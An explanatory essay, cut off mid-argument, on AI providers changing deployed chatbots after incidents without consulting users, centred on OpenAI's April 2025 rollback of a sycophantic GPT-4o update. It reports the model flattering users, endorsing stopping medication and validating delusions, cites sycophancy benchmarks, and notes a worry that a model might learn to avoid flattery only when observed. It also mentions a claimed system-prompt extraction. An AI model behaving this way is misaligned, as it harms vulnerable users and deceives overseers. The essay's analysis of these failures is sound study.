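# Fast Changes to Deployed AI Behavior After Incidents, Made Without Consulting Users

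## How providers change a deployed AI system, and whose consent they seek

Companies that run AI systems such as ChatGPT, known as providers, keep changing them after release. A provider may retrain the underlying model, rewrite the standing instructions given to it, or adjust the software around it, and everyone who uses the system then gets the new behavior. Providers plan most of these changes in advance, but they make others after an incident, which is a failure of the system's behavior that the provider, its users or the authorities think needs a response. A fast fix is a change that a provider makes within hours or weeks of an incident, without asking the people it affects.

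OpenAI made a fast change to a deployed system in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in detail. Hundreds of millions of people use systems of this kind, and a provider can change overnight how a system treats all its users. When it may do so without asking them depends partly on engineering, since some changes are quick and easy to reverse and others are neither. It also depends on what gives a company the standing to decide for so many people.

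### Where a provider can change behavior

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a provider can make to a running AI system into three layers. The model layer is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. The system layer consists of the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions, which the model reads before each conversation), the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, the tools and documents the model can reach, and the routing that determines which model answers a request. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API (the interface through which other companies build on the model), as well as a switch of models in the middle of a session.

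Training new weights takes the longest. OpenAI trains a base model on examples of good responses and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Staff test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate and evaluate it. In roughly a year, OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Returning to an earlier version, called a rollback, is much faster because the provider already has the old weights. The April 2025 rollback took about 24 hours, as OpenAI worked to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

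A system prompt is text, so a provider can change it without retraining the model. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night and began the slower rollback on Monday. Such edits are imprecise because a model interprets each instruction together with the rest of its context, so a sentence meant to stop one failure can also change answers on subjects its writer never considered.

Classifiers are usually smaller models that check requests or answers and block some of them. A provider can make an existing classifier stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks, while a new one needs training and testing. Routing sends certain conversations to a different model without changing any of the models. A provider can also switch off a product feature, such as memory or image generation. A stopgap is a measure that limits or disables a function until a lasting repair is ready.

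| What the provider changes | Usual time needed | How the provider takes it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, by new training | Weeks to months | Rollback, in about a day |
| System prompt | Hours | Restore the old text |
| Classifiers | Hours for a stricter threshold, longer for a new classifier | Reset the threshold or reinstate the old classifier |
| Routing | Hours | Restore the old routing rule |
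| Product features | Hours to switch off, longer to repair | Switch the feature on again |

OpenAI's account supports the times for the rollback and the system prompt. The others are rough estimates. "Taking back" a change here means only restoring the old settings, since the provider cannot recall advice that users have already acted on.

Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance frameworks apply mostly to the model layer, although many changes happen at the system layer. If so, outside rules least constrain the changes providers can make fastest. A provider can alter a classifier without changing the model's weights or telling anyone. Abraham and Bucknall would count this as a silent update, a change that materially affects users' experience without public disclosure. A product's name is also a poor guide to whether the system has changed. Developers could call DeepSeek's model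 under the same name, deepseek-chat, for nineteen months while the company replaced the system behind it across ten documented releases.

### What a published specification is

Some providers publish a specification, a document that states how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI has had one, the Model Spec, since 2024. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the Spec is "not a claim" that the models already behave this way perfectly. Its writers usually target behavior zero to three months ahead of the present.

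OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from its Model Spec. Training may lag behind a revision, or it may teach the model something that conflicts with the Spec, which the company says it treats as a serious bug. No training run covers every situation that arises in use, and a model that learned to give the right answers for the wrong reasons can behave wrongly in a new situation. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied the February 2025 version, reported that models had become better at following the document but could still improve in some areas. The company has since released test scenarios that measure how far its models depart from the Spec.

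The text contains both hard rules and defaults. Neither users nor developers can override a hard rule, such as the ban on helping to build a bomb. A default, such as tone, applies until somebody asks for something else. A fix that changes a default affects users less than one that adds a hard rule, because they can often tell the model to return to its old behavior.

After an incident, a specification is most useful for diagnosis, because readers can check whether the company intended the behavior. By this test, ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was a malfunction, since OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it. The Spec is less useful for judging the fix. OpenAI notes that it describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. A provider can therefore tighten a classifier or remove a feature, and change what millions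 of people can do, without changing its specification. The Spec does limit how OpenAI uses system messages, which are one way to change behavior quickly. OpenAI commits never to use them to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

Users do not approve OpenAI's Model Spec. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose changes, a broad group from different departments approves the final version, and outsiders can send comments. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) raises the same objection to Anthropic's 79-page constitution of January 2026. Abiri argues that the document is admirably open about the company's intentions, but that this openness does not mean the people who have to live with the result have authorized it.

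### What counts as asking users

Providers gather users' views in several ways, but not all of them are consultation. In a useful sense of the word, consultation means asking affected people for their views before a decision, in a way that can change it. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) sets a higher bar, procedural standing, which is the capacity of affected people to influence, contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about a system. Consultation gives people influence but need not let them veto or appeal a decision.

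Ratings and A/B tests are the most common source of user input. In an A/B test, the provider gives a candidate model to a small share of users before the full launch and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI went ahead with a launch in April 2025 largely because results like these were good, although some of its expert testers had doubts. Such testing is still not consultation, because a user who approves of a flattering answer is judging only that answer, and may not know that anyone is deciding whether the model should flatter people.

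People do state a view through a feedback form, but usually too late to count as consultation, because a standing form mostly collects complaints about what the provider has already done. Those complaints can shape a later decision, and OpenAI credits public feedback, some of it from forms, with many changes to the Spec. The same form would amount to consultation if the provider announced a proposed change and read the replies before deciding.

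Expert advice can come early and can stop a launch. A psychiatrist who advises on how a chatbot should answer a suicidal user contributes knowledge that an opinion poll would not. But the psychiatrist is there to say what would work, and has no mandate to accept drawbacks on users' behalf. The in-house testers who try each new ChatGPT model are even further removed from the people affected, because they work for the company that makes the decision.

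Organized public input comes closest to consultation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project in which the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. A model instructed to apply the Spec ranked the same answers, and the participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated procedure turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, then adopted some, deferred others and set some aside. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), it rejected proposals for custom political content and the generation of erotica because of the risks.

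This was a weak form of consultation. Affected people spoke first and the text changed as a result, but they never reviewed the Spec itself, and nobody asked them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. They also judged each behavior in isolation, so a participant could favor allowing erotica without weighing the safety of children. OpenAI acknowledges these limits and adds that a process with many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy. It also says that it is less likely to change a rule the higher it ranks in the Spec's hierarchy. Public input therefore has the least effect on the hard rules, and a fix after a dangerous incident may well involve one of those.

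Even a well-run public consultation may have no effect on a provider's later rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution. About half of the result overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public version showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's version, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution makes no reference to the experiment. The 2023 exercise therefore served as research, and hardly as consultation on the later document.

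Recruiting a thousand people, interpreting their answers and reviewing the proposals take far longer than editing a system prompt, so a provider that wants public views on an emergency measure has to collect them before or after the change.

### Good results and the right to decide

Whether a provider does wrong by making a successful fix without consulting anyone depends on legitimacy, the standing of a decision-maker to settle a matter for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates two senses. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if people believe in it. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if its power is in fact justified. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the descriptive sense and argues from the history of social media that useful services do not earn their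 owners recognition as rulers. Platforms gave far more people the means to speak, but the public still asked why a few firms should set the terms. Whether a provider was entitled to act is a normative question, however, because users may put up with a decision that the company had no right to make.

Most of the philosophical work concerns states. Unlike a state, a provider cannot jail anyone, and a user can close the account. But the concepts also apply outside government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy as a method of collective decision-making that families, voluntary organizations and economic firms can use as well as states. The part that applies to AI is the narrower problem of one party deciding for many people who disagree with each other.

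Instrumentalism holds that good results justify authority. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that because political power is power of some people over others, only protecting the interests or rights of those others could justify it. He concludes that no way of distributing power is justified apart from the quality of its outcomes. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, Arneson (2003) holds that a democratic government is legitimate when its operation over time produces better consequences than any feasible alternative. If the same test applies to providers, one patch that happened to work would prove little. The company would have to show that, over many incidents, its habit of acting alone does better than workable arrangements in which users had a say.

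A provider might defend changing a system without users' consent by saying that it built the model, has the logs, and knows more during an incident than anyone outside. In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, Peter (2020) discusses views that base authority on superior knowledge of this sort, on people's will, or on the facts about what is right. Peter raises an objection to each and defends a hybrid. A common objection to the appeal to knowledge is that it confuses expertise in a subject with authority over people.

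Instrumentalism also needs a standard of success. Peter (2008) notes in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* that it presupposes an ideal outcome that one can identify independently of the process. That outcome is fairly easy to identify when a chatbot recommends a lethal dose of a drug, but much harder when the complaint is that the chatbot is too blunt about politics. Political content is one of the subjects on which OpenAI's participants disagreed with the Spec.

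Proceduralism starts from disagreement of that kind. If people share no standard for judging results, the way a decision is made has to matter in itself, and on the pure form of the view a fair procedure is all that legitimacy requires. Its defenders argue that an equal say lets people who disagree visibly treat one another as equals, or that it keeps some from being subordinate to the decisions of others. David Estlund, a critic, replies that flipping a coin is fair too, so fairness alone cannot explain what is special about democracy. No major AI provider gives users an equal say in anything, so by strict proceduralist standards their slow, carefully planned changes are wrong along with the fast ones. Acting quickly adds a further wrong only if the provider would otherwise have consulted somebody. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) locates the larger problem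 in what it calls structure, meaning who sets a system's objectives and which groups have a voice in its development, and consultation about a single fix would not change either of these.

Many philosophers hold a mixed view, on which both procedure and results count. Estlund's version requires a procedure that is better than random at reaching good decisions and that all qualified points of view can accept. Because it requires both, it does not by itself let a provider trade one for the other. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, does allow a trade. Mittiga distinguishes foundational legitimacy, which depends on keeping people safe, from contingent legitimacy, which depends on using power in ways that those subject to it could accept. A government can satisfy both in normal times, but they may conflict in an emergency, and then safety takes priority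 over any particular procedural demand. Mittiga offers this as a warning about what emergencies do to politics. Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace have objected that emergency powers are inherently dangerous, and Mittiga (2025) responds in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*. Applied to AI, the mixed view implies that a good enough result can sometimes outweigh a procedural defect but does not remove it.

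A hypothetical case shows where views differ. One Sunday, a provider learns that its chatbot has told several users to double their dose of a heart drug. That night, it adds an instruction to the system prompt to refuse all questions about doses. This stops the dangerous answers, but also the correct ones that people caring for sick relatives had relied on. The provider did not consult these carers first.

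An instrumentalist weighs the poisonings that the instruction prevented against the help that the carers lost, and asks whether a narrower instruction would have worked as well. A proceduralist objects that the carers had no say in a rule that now binds them, whatever the result of that comparison. Someone who holds the mixed view accepts the danger as an excuse for not consulting the carers on Sunday night. The excuse is weaker by the following weekend, because the provider has had time to ask, and it would never have applied to a change that only made the chatbot more polite.

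Suppose that on Wednesday the engineers trace the bad answers to a faulty drug database, which a colleague had happened to disconnect on Sunday afternoon, so the new line prevented nothing. An instrumentalist who judges by actual results must count the fix as a loss, while the proceduralist's complaint is unchanged. Someone with the mixed view has to decide whether the excuse required a real danger or only good reason to fear one.

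## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI quickly withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with users or praises them at the expense of the truth. The withdrawal is unusually well documented for a fast fix. OpenAI published two accounts of it within about a week of the update's launch, and reporters later interviewed staff who had worked on it.

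### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. Some posted funny examples, such as its enthusiasm for a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more serious reports from users that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication and had told one person, who heard radio signals through the walls, that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

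OpenAI spent the weekend watching usage data and feedback. By Sunday it had decided that the model was misbehaving, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports wording from the old and new prompts that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted. The old prompt included an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe", and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI had not confirmed this when the developer Simon Willison wrote about it three days later.

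The rollback began on Monday, April 28, and took about 24 hours. On Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that free users were back on the earlier version and that paying users would probably follow that day (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). OpenAI published a short explanation late on Tuesday and a much longer one on Friday, May 2.

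The rollback replaced the faulty GPT-4o update with an earlier version that was less sycophantic but still flattered users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the faulty update HH and the restored version, from late March, GG. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

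### How a reward for approval produced flattery

OpenAI's training reward signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. Training favors answers with the highest total score, so the weight of each signal matters as much as what it measures.

An example with invented numbers shows how adding a signal based on user ratings can favor flattery. Suppose a candid reply to a weak business plan scores 0.8 for honest help and 0.5 for likely thumbs-up ratings, while a gushing reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings signal has weight *w* and the honest-help signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid reply's total is 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the gushing reply's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The gushing reply scores higher when *w* is more than one third. This can happen without anyone intending to reward flattery, because adding a signal reduces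 the relative weight of the existing ones.

The April update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. Similarly, in the toy example, three changes that each added 0.15 to *w* would be harmless alone but would tip the balance together. OpenAI did not give the actual weights. It also suspected that memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

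OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the short explanation of April 29, had said more simply that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer just after reading it, so it cannot reflect later outcomes, such as a business failing six months later or the praise becoming tiresome by the end of the week.

### Why the tests did not stop it

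OpenAI checked each candidate model in several ways before launch, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users and on high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered math, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results were generally good. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

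OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule against flattery, but OpenAI had no launch test for it. This gap was avoidable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The A/B tests measured users' reactions, and HH did very well. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The main warning came from the experts who try out each model by hand. OpenAI says some of them found the behavior slightly "off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers worried more about tone and style. The Times's sources remember a clearer warning. They say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

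These accounts are hard to reconcile, although in both, OpenAI launched the model because users liked it. If the employees are right, the company overruled a specific objection, which is worse than overlooking vague unease.

### Which decisions left time to ask

OpenAI made at least four decisions in this episode without consulting users, and only some of them were urgent.

OpenAI had time to consult users before the launch. GPT-4o was already working, and neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions any danger that the update had to avert. The company was already showing the new version to a sample of users, so it could have told them what was different and asked whether they wanted it as the default. Waiting would have lost OpenAI some competitive advantage and delayed some improvements for users, but neither would have been an emergency.

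On Sunday night, by contrast, people were reporting that ChatGPT had encouraged them to abandon treatment, there was no time to recruit a panel of users, and the edit was easy to reverse. Users probably could not have added anything they had not already said in public.

Much the same goes for withdrawing HH on Monday, but the choice of a replacement was less clear-cut. Keeping GG meant accepting some flattery in return for better math and code, a trade that a programmer and a lonely teenager might well judge differently. OpenAI could hardly have settled that with its users in one day, but it had the following months to do so, because GPT-4o remained the default model until August. The question was also serious. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died, although it did not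 tie those cases to a particular version.

The launch process changes that OpenAI announced on May 2 were not urgent either, since it had already withdrawn the faulty model. Many were technical, and few users could have said much about how to build an offline evaluation. But how bad a problem must be to stop a launch is partly a question of values, and OpenAI could have published its answer as a draft for comment.

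### Why users' approval misled the company

The update, HH, would probably have won a majority vote among OpenAI's A/B testers. This counts against simply giving users more influence as a remedy for unilateral decisions, because users' reactions had shaped the update both in training and in the decision to launch it.

The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Nolan, compared the episode to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the original Coca-Cola in taste tests and then provoked a public revolt. The comparison suggests that people prefer a flattering answer in a side-by-side test but cannot stand flattery in every answer. This explanation fits the complaints well but fits the data on daily return less well, since those testers had used HH for more than one answer and kept coming back. Perhaps HH was still a novelty, or perhaps many people simply liked it. The complaints on social media came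 from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical.

Flattery also affects the judgment of the person giving the rating, so a satisfaction survey will not detect sycophancy that raises satisfaction. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Talking to agreeable models also made people more certain of their attitudes and raised their opinion of their own intelligence.

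How much damage user approval can do depends on where it enters the process. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that an A/B test supplies only one bit of information per proposed update: whether to ship it. Its author therefore doubts that such tests had shaped models much so far. Ratings used as a reward signal have more influence because they affect training on one answer after another. In April 2025 OpenAI used approval in both places. Both the training and the A/B test favored whatever pleased people in the moment, so the test could not serve as an independent check on the training.

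To give considered consent, testers would have to do more than give a rating. They would need to know that the new version praised them more and disagreed with them less. They would also need to use both versions for a few weeks, ideally on questions where they could later find out whether they or the model had been right, and then say which version they wanted as the default. Some might still choose the more flattering version for themselves, but they would at least be judging which version should be the default, which is what OpenAI had to decide.

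### Two explanations and a list of promises

Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called OpenAI's April 29 post "relatively thin" and thought it more notable that the company had published anything at all about a bug in a chatbot's personality. A user on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained that the post's talk of making the personality more "intuitive" sidestepped the problem and that nobody was accountable.

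The May 2 post got a much better reception. Willison was delighted with it and likened it to a good engineering post-mortem after an outage. To him the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the people who had actually talked to the model. OpenAI had come to a similar view, and most of its promises concerned the launch process:

- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' judgment and the A/B results look good.
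- Sycophancy tests become part of the launch process, along with better tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go through an "alpha" phase, in which users who opt in can comment before launch.
- OpenAI explains the known limitations of its updates and announces even subtle ones, as it did in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for a change of default personality in January 2026.

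In its April 29 post, OpenAI also said it planned to offer a choice of personalities, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and explore "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behavior.

Only the alpha phase and the democratic feedback would let users give their views before a decision. OpenAI promised the alpha phase only for "some cases", and people who volunteer to test chatbots are probably not much like those who ask one whether to stop their medication. The commitment to block launches seems a sensible correction after HH, but it moves influence from users to experts, since an employee's doubts can now outweigh the public's ratings.

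At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorized the launch, what OpenAI had done to verify its fixes, and whether the company had told people who received bad advice that it came from a faulty model. OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its corrections and had not arranged for anyone independent to check them.

Others doubted that a quick fix would be enough. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies train models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that telling a model not to flatter might only teach it not to flatter when people would notice.

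### Whether later versions still flatter users

OpenAI released GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025 and has since retired GPT-4o. By OpenAI's own measures, the newer models handle vulnerable users much better. Its October 2025 report, *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, says experts found 39 percent fewer undesired responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. In a deliberately hard automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the update scored 92 percent for compliance with the desired behavior. The previous GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released as an improvement on GPT-4o, scored only 27 percent.

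Independent researchers also find progress, though less of it. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, manic ideas or pseudoscience, and in half of the conversations research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface. In those conversations, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5, with stronger instances weighted more heavily. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and flattered the user more often than it pushed back. The human graders agreed with each other only moderately.

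Such results also become outdated quickly. When Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025, good behaviors far outnumbered bad ones. In an August test under the same model name, bad behaviors had outnumbered good ones by roughly ten to one.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested various models on 589 excerpts from the real chat histories of 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Each model replied to excerpts that ended with a user's message, and another model judged the replies. About 64 percent of the excerpts came from chats with GPT-4o.

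| Share of replies showing the behavior | Original chats | GPT-4o, retested | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relationship-building, such as romantic affinity | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The original chats score worst partly because Moore and colleagues picked excerpts in which the behavior had occurred. Comparing the last two columns is fairer, and GPT-5.4 does better throughout. However, GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, also scored about 21 percent on sycophancy. OpenAI seems to have returned to its level before GPT-4o on that measure, but its progress on delusions is new, since GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3 percent on them.

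The sample was small, at 18 people, and the judge matched human labels only 77.9 percent of the time. The excerpts were also short, at up to 20 messages, and longer histories led to worse responses. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, a model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time, and adding 350 earlier messages raised that rate to 41.1 percent.

A model can recognize that a user is in trouble and still respond badly. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic et al., 2026) tested 15 models on the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated slide into psychosis. GPT-4o first described the situation in clinical terms on day 22, and it advised the user to take a break from the chatbot once, on day 28. The two versions of GPT-5.1 first used clinical terms on days 7 and 14, but neither advised a break, and both offered themselves as a source of support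 instead. Each model went through the script only once, so the exact days mean little. An earlier reaction is also not always better. Claude Haiku 4.5 turned clinical on day 3, which the paper judged premature.

The most recent test, *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), covers plain factual disagreement. It uses a language model to play a stubborn user who believes something false and makes a new argument every turn. The tested model fails if it states the falsehood as true in its own voice. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, failed on 25 of 100 false claims within 5 turns and on 65 within 25 turns. It did better on 100 questions that rested on a stereotype, failing on none within 5 turns and on 20 within 25 turns.

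With these false claims, a test that stopped after five turns would have missed 40 of the 65 failures. That matters for the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised to run before each launch, even though few real users argue for 25 turns about how stoplights detect cars, one of the test questions. GPT-5.6 Terra still did better on the false claims than the three other commercial models.

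## When urgency justifies acting before consulting

The natural defense of OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to the system prompt in April 2025 is an argument from necessity, which has five premises:

1. Serious harm is under way or about to begin.
2. Consultation would take longer than the harm allows.
3. The fix will probably work.
4. No less intrusive fix would do.
5. The fix lasts no longer than the need for it.

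If all five are true, the provider may act first and consult afterwards. Health authorities use a similar list because they too restrict many people at short notice to protect some of them. *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* (Allen and Selgelid, 2017) examines an influential version by Childress and colleagues, which requires a measure to be effective, proportionate, necessary and the least infringing one available, and requires the authority to justify it publicly.

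### How serious and how certain the harm must be

The philosopher Tom Sorell, in *Emergencies and Politics* (2013), defines emergencies as situations, often unforeseen, that risk great harm or loss and require quick action. He argues that they can justify acts that would normally be wrong, such as stealing to save a life when there is no other way. Skipping a consultation is a smaller wrong than most thefts, so a smaller danger may justify it.

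Tanguay-Renaud (2009), in *Making Sense of 'Public' Emergencies*, criticizes Sorell's earlier work for concentrating on worst cases such as all-out war. Emergencies differ in how severe, likely and imminent the threatened harm is, and Tanguay-Renaud holds that these differences affect what a government may do. The same seems right for AI incidents, few of which resemble a war. A provider has to show that the danger was great enough to justify what it did, not just that the incident was an emergency.

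A provider may also act when there is no danger, as in the hypothetical heart drug case, where a colleague had already disconnected the faulty database. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar 2012) discusses a case with the same structure, in which a man shoots an attacker dead, not knowing that a hidden button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. Lazar counts the killing as necessary because a reasonable person with the same evidence would have seen no gentler way to survive. A defender who throws a grenade when a single shot would have been enough fails this test, even if by luck nobody dies. By this standard, a provider may act on reasonable evidence of danger, but a good outcome does not justify a reckless fix.

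Much then depends on what evidence counts as available, which Lazar does not specify. Anyone on duty that Sunday could have asked the chatbot one of the reported questions again and found that the bad answers had stopped. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies offering AI assistants for extended use owe users duties like a trustee's, including a duty to find out what they could reasonably know. If Lange is right, the provider is not excused by not knowing that the bad answers had stopped, because it could have found out with a two-minute test.

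Under international law, reasonable fear of harm is not enough to excuse breaking a treaty. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989, later abandoned it, and pleaded ecological necessity. In the *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)*, decided in 1997, the International Court of Justice accepted that necessity can excuse a breach of a treaty and that Hungary's environment was an essential interest. But it rejected the plea, partly because scientific uncertainty could not by itself establish a "grave and imminent peril".

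But Hungary had time to commission studies, while an engineer dealing with a chatbot that recommends double doses may have only an hour. Under a sensible rule, providers could act on reasonable suspicion at first but would need firmer evidence the longer the fix stays in place.

### Whether there is time to ask

How long a consultation takes depends partly on what the provider has prepared. Sorell uses "domesticating" emergencies to mean developing routines that contain familiar dangers, such as fire drills and ambulance procedures. The worse an avoidable emergency would be, the stronger the duty to prevent or domesticate it.

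A provider with no way to reach a cross-section of its users will never have time to consult them during an incident. With a standing panel, it might get an answer in days. That would still be too slow for the heart drug, but many incidents unfold over a week or more. If the provider could have set up a panel cheaply and did not, it is partly responsible for the shortage of time.

### Choosing among fixes

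Allen and Selgelid call a measure necessary if no milder one would achieve the same end. Requiring a fix to be the only possible one would be too strict, because there is almost always another. In their example, taken from Childress and colleagues, detaining tuberculosis patients is unnecessary if paying them to complete their treatment works as well. They point out that this test doesn't determine whether the harsher measure is necessary when it also works better.

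For such cases, Lazar proposes comparing a measure with every less harmful alternative and asking whether the additional harm it would prevent justifies the additional harm it risks. The invented figures below illustrate this comparison for three ways of dealing with the heart drug.

| Fix | Harm inflicted | Harm averted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a warning to every answer about doses | 5 | 40 |
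| Refuse questions about the heart drug | 10 | 90 |
| Refuse all questions about doses | 40 | 95 |

The warning, refusing questions about the heart drug, and refusing all questions about doses each avert more harm than they inflict, so each is proportionate when compared with doing nothing. But refusing all questions about doses is unnecessary, because it inflicts 30 more units of harm than refusing those about the heart drug and averts only 5 more. Refusing questions about the heart drug meets the test of necessity, because it inflicts only 5 more units than the warning and averts 50 more.

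Lazar would also let a defender choose the gentler, less effective option out of reluctance to hurt the attacker. A provider has less freedom to choose the warning, because it would be risking its users' safety rather than its own.

Self-defense is also a poor analogy for deciding how much each user's losses count. Lazar gives an attacker's interests less weight than a victim's, while a bystander keeps strong moral protection. The carers who lose correct answers about doses are bystanders, so the provider has to count their losses in full. It could discount the losses of people who were using the chatbot to hurt others, such as a stalker who can no longer use it to find an address.

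A narrower fix counts as available even if it takes the provider more money or work. In the *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros* case, the Court said that Hungary could have protected the riverbed by discharging gravel into the river, or supplied Budapest by treating the water, although treatment would clearly have been more expensive. By the same reasoning, a provider cannot call a broad refusal necessary just because a narrow one would require six engineers to work all night.

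A provider also doesn't have to choose only one fix. Allen and Selgelid warn that requiring the single least infringing measure could exclude combinations that do more good overall. OpenAI's prompt edit and rollback in April 2025 were such a combination.

### What waiting costs

A small illustrative model, with invented numbers, shows how the premises interact. A fault does harm *h* per day until someone fixes it. The fix stops the fault completely but does harm *c* per day, for example by blocking useful answers. Consultation takes *d* days, and users reject the fix with probability *q*. If the fix is already running when they reject it, reversing it does harm *s*, because users have to adjust a second time.

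From the end of the consultation onward, both courses lead to the same result, with the fix either in place or not. Only the earlier costs and the cost of reversal differ. Waiting costs *h·d*, and acting first costs *c·d* + *q·s* on average, so acting first is better if

*h·d* > *c·d* + *q·s*.

Suppose that *d* = 14, *c* = 10, *q* = 0.3 and *s* = 200. Acting first causes 140 + 60 = 200 units of harm. If the fault does 100 units of harm a day, waiting causes 1,400 and the provider should act at once. If it does 5 units a day, waiting causes 70 and the provider should consult first. The two options cause equal harm when the fault does about 14.3 units a day.

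Dividing both sides by *d* gives *h* > *c* + *q·s*/*d*, which shows what moves the break-even point:

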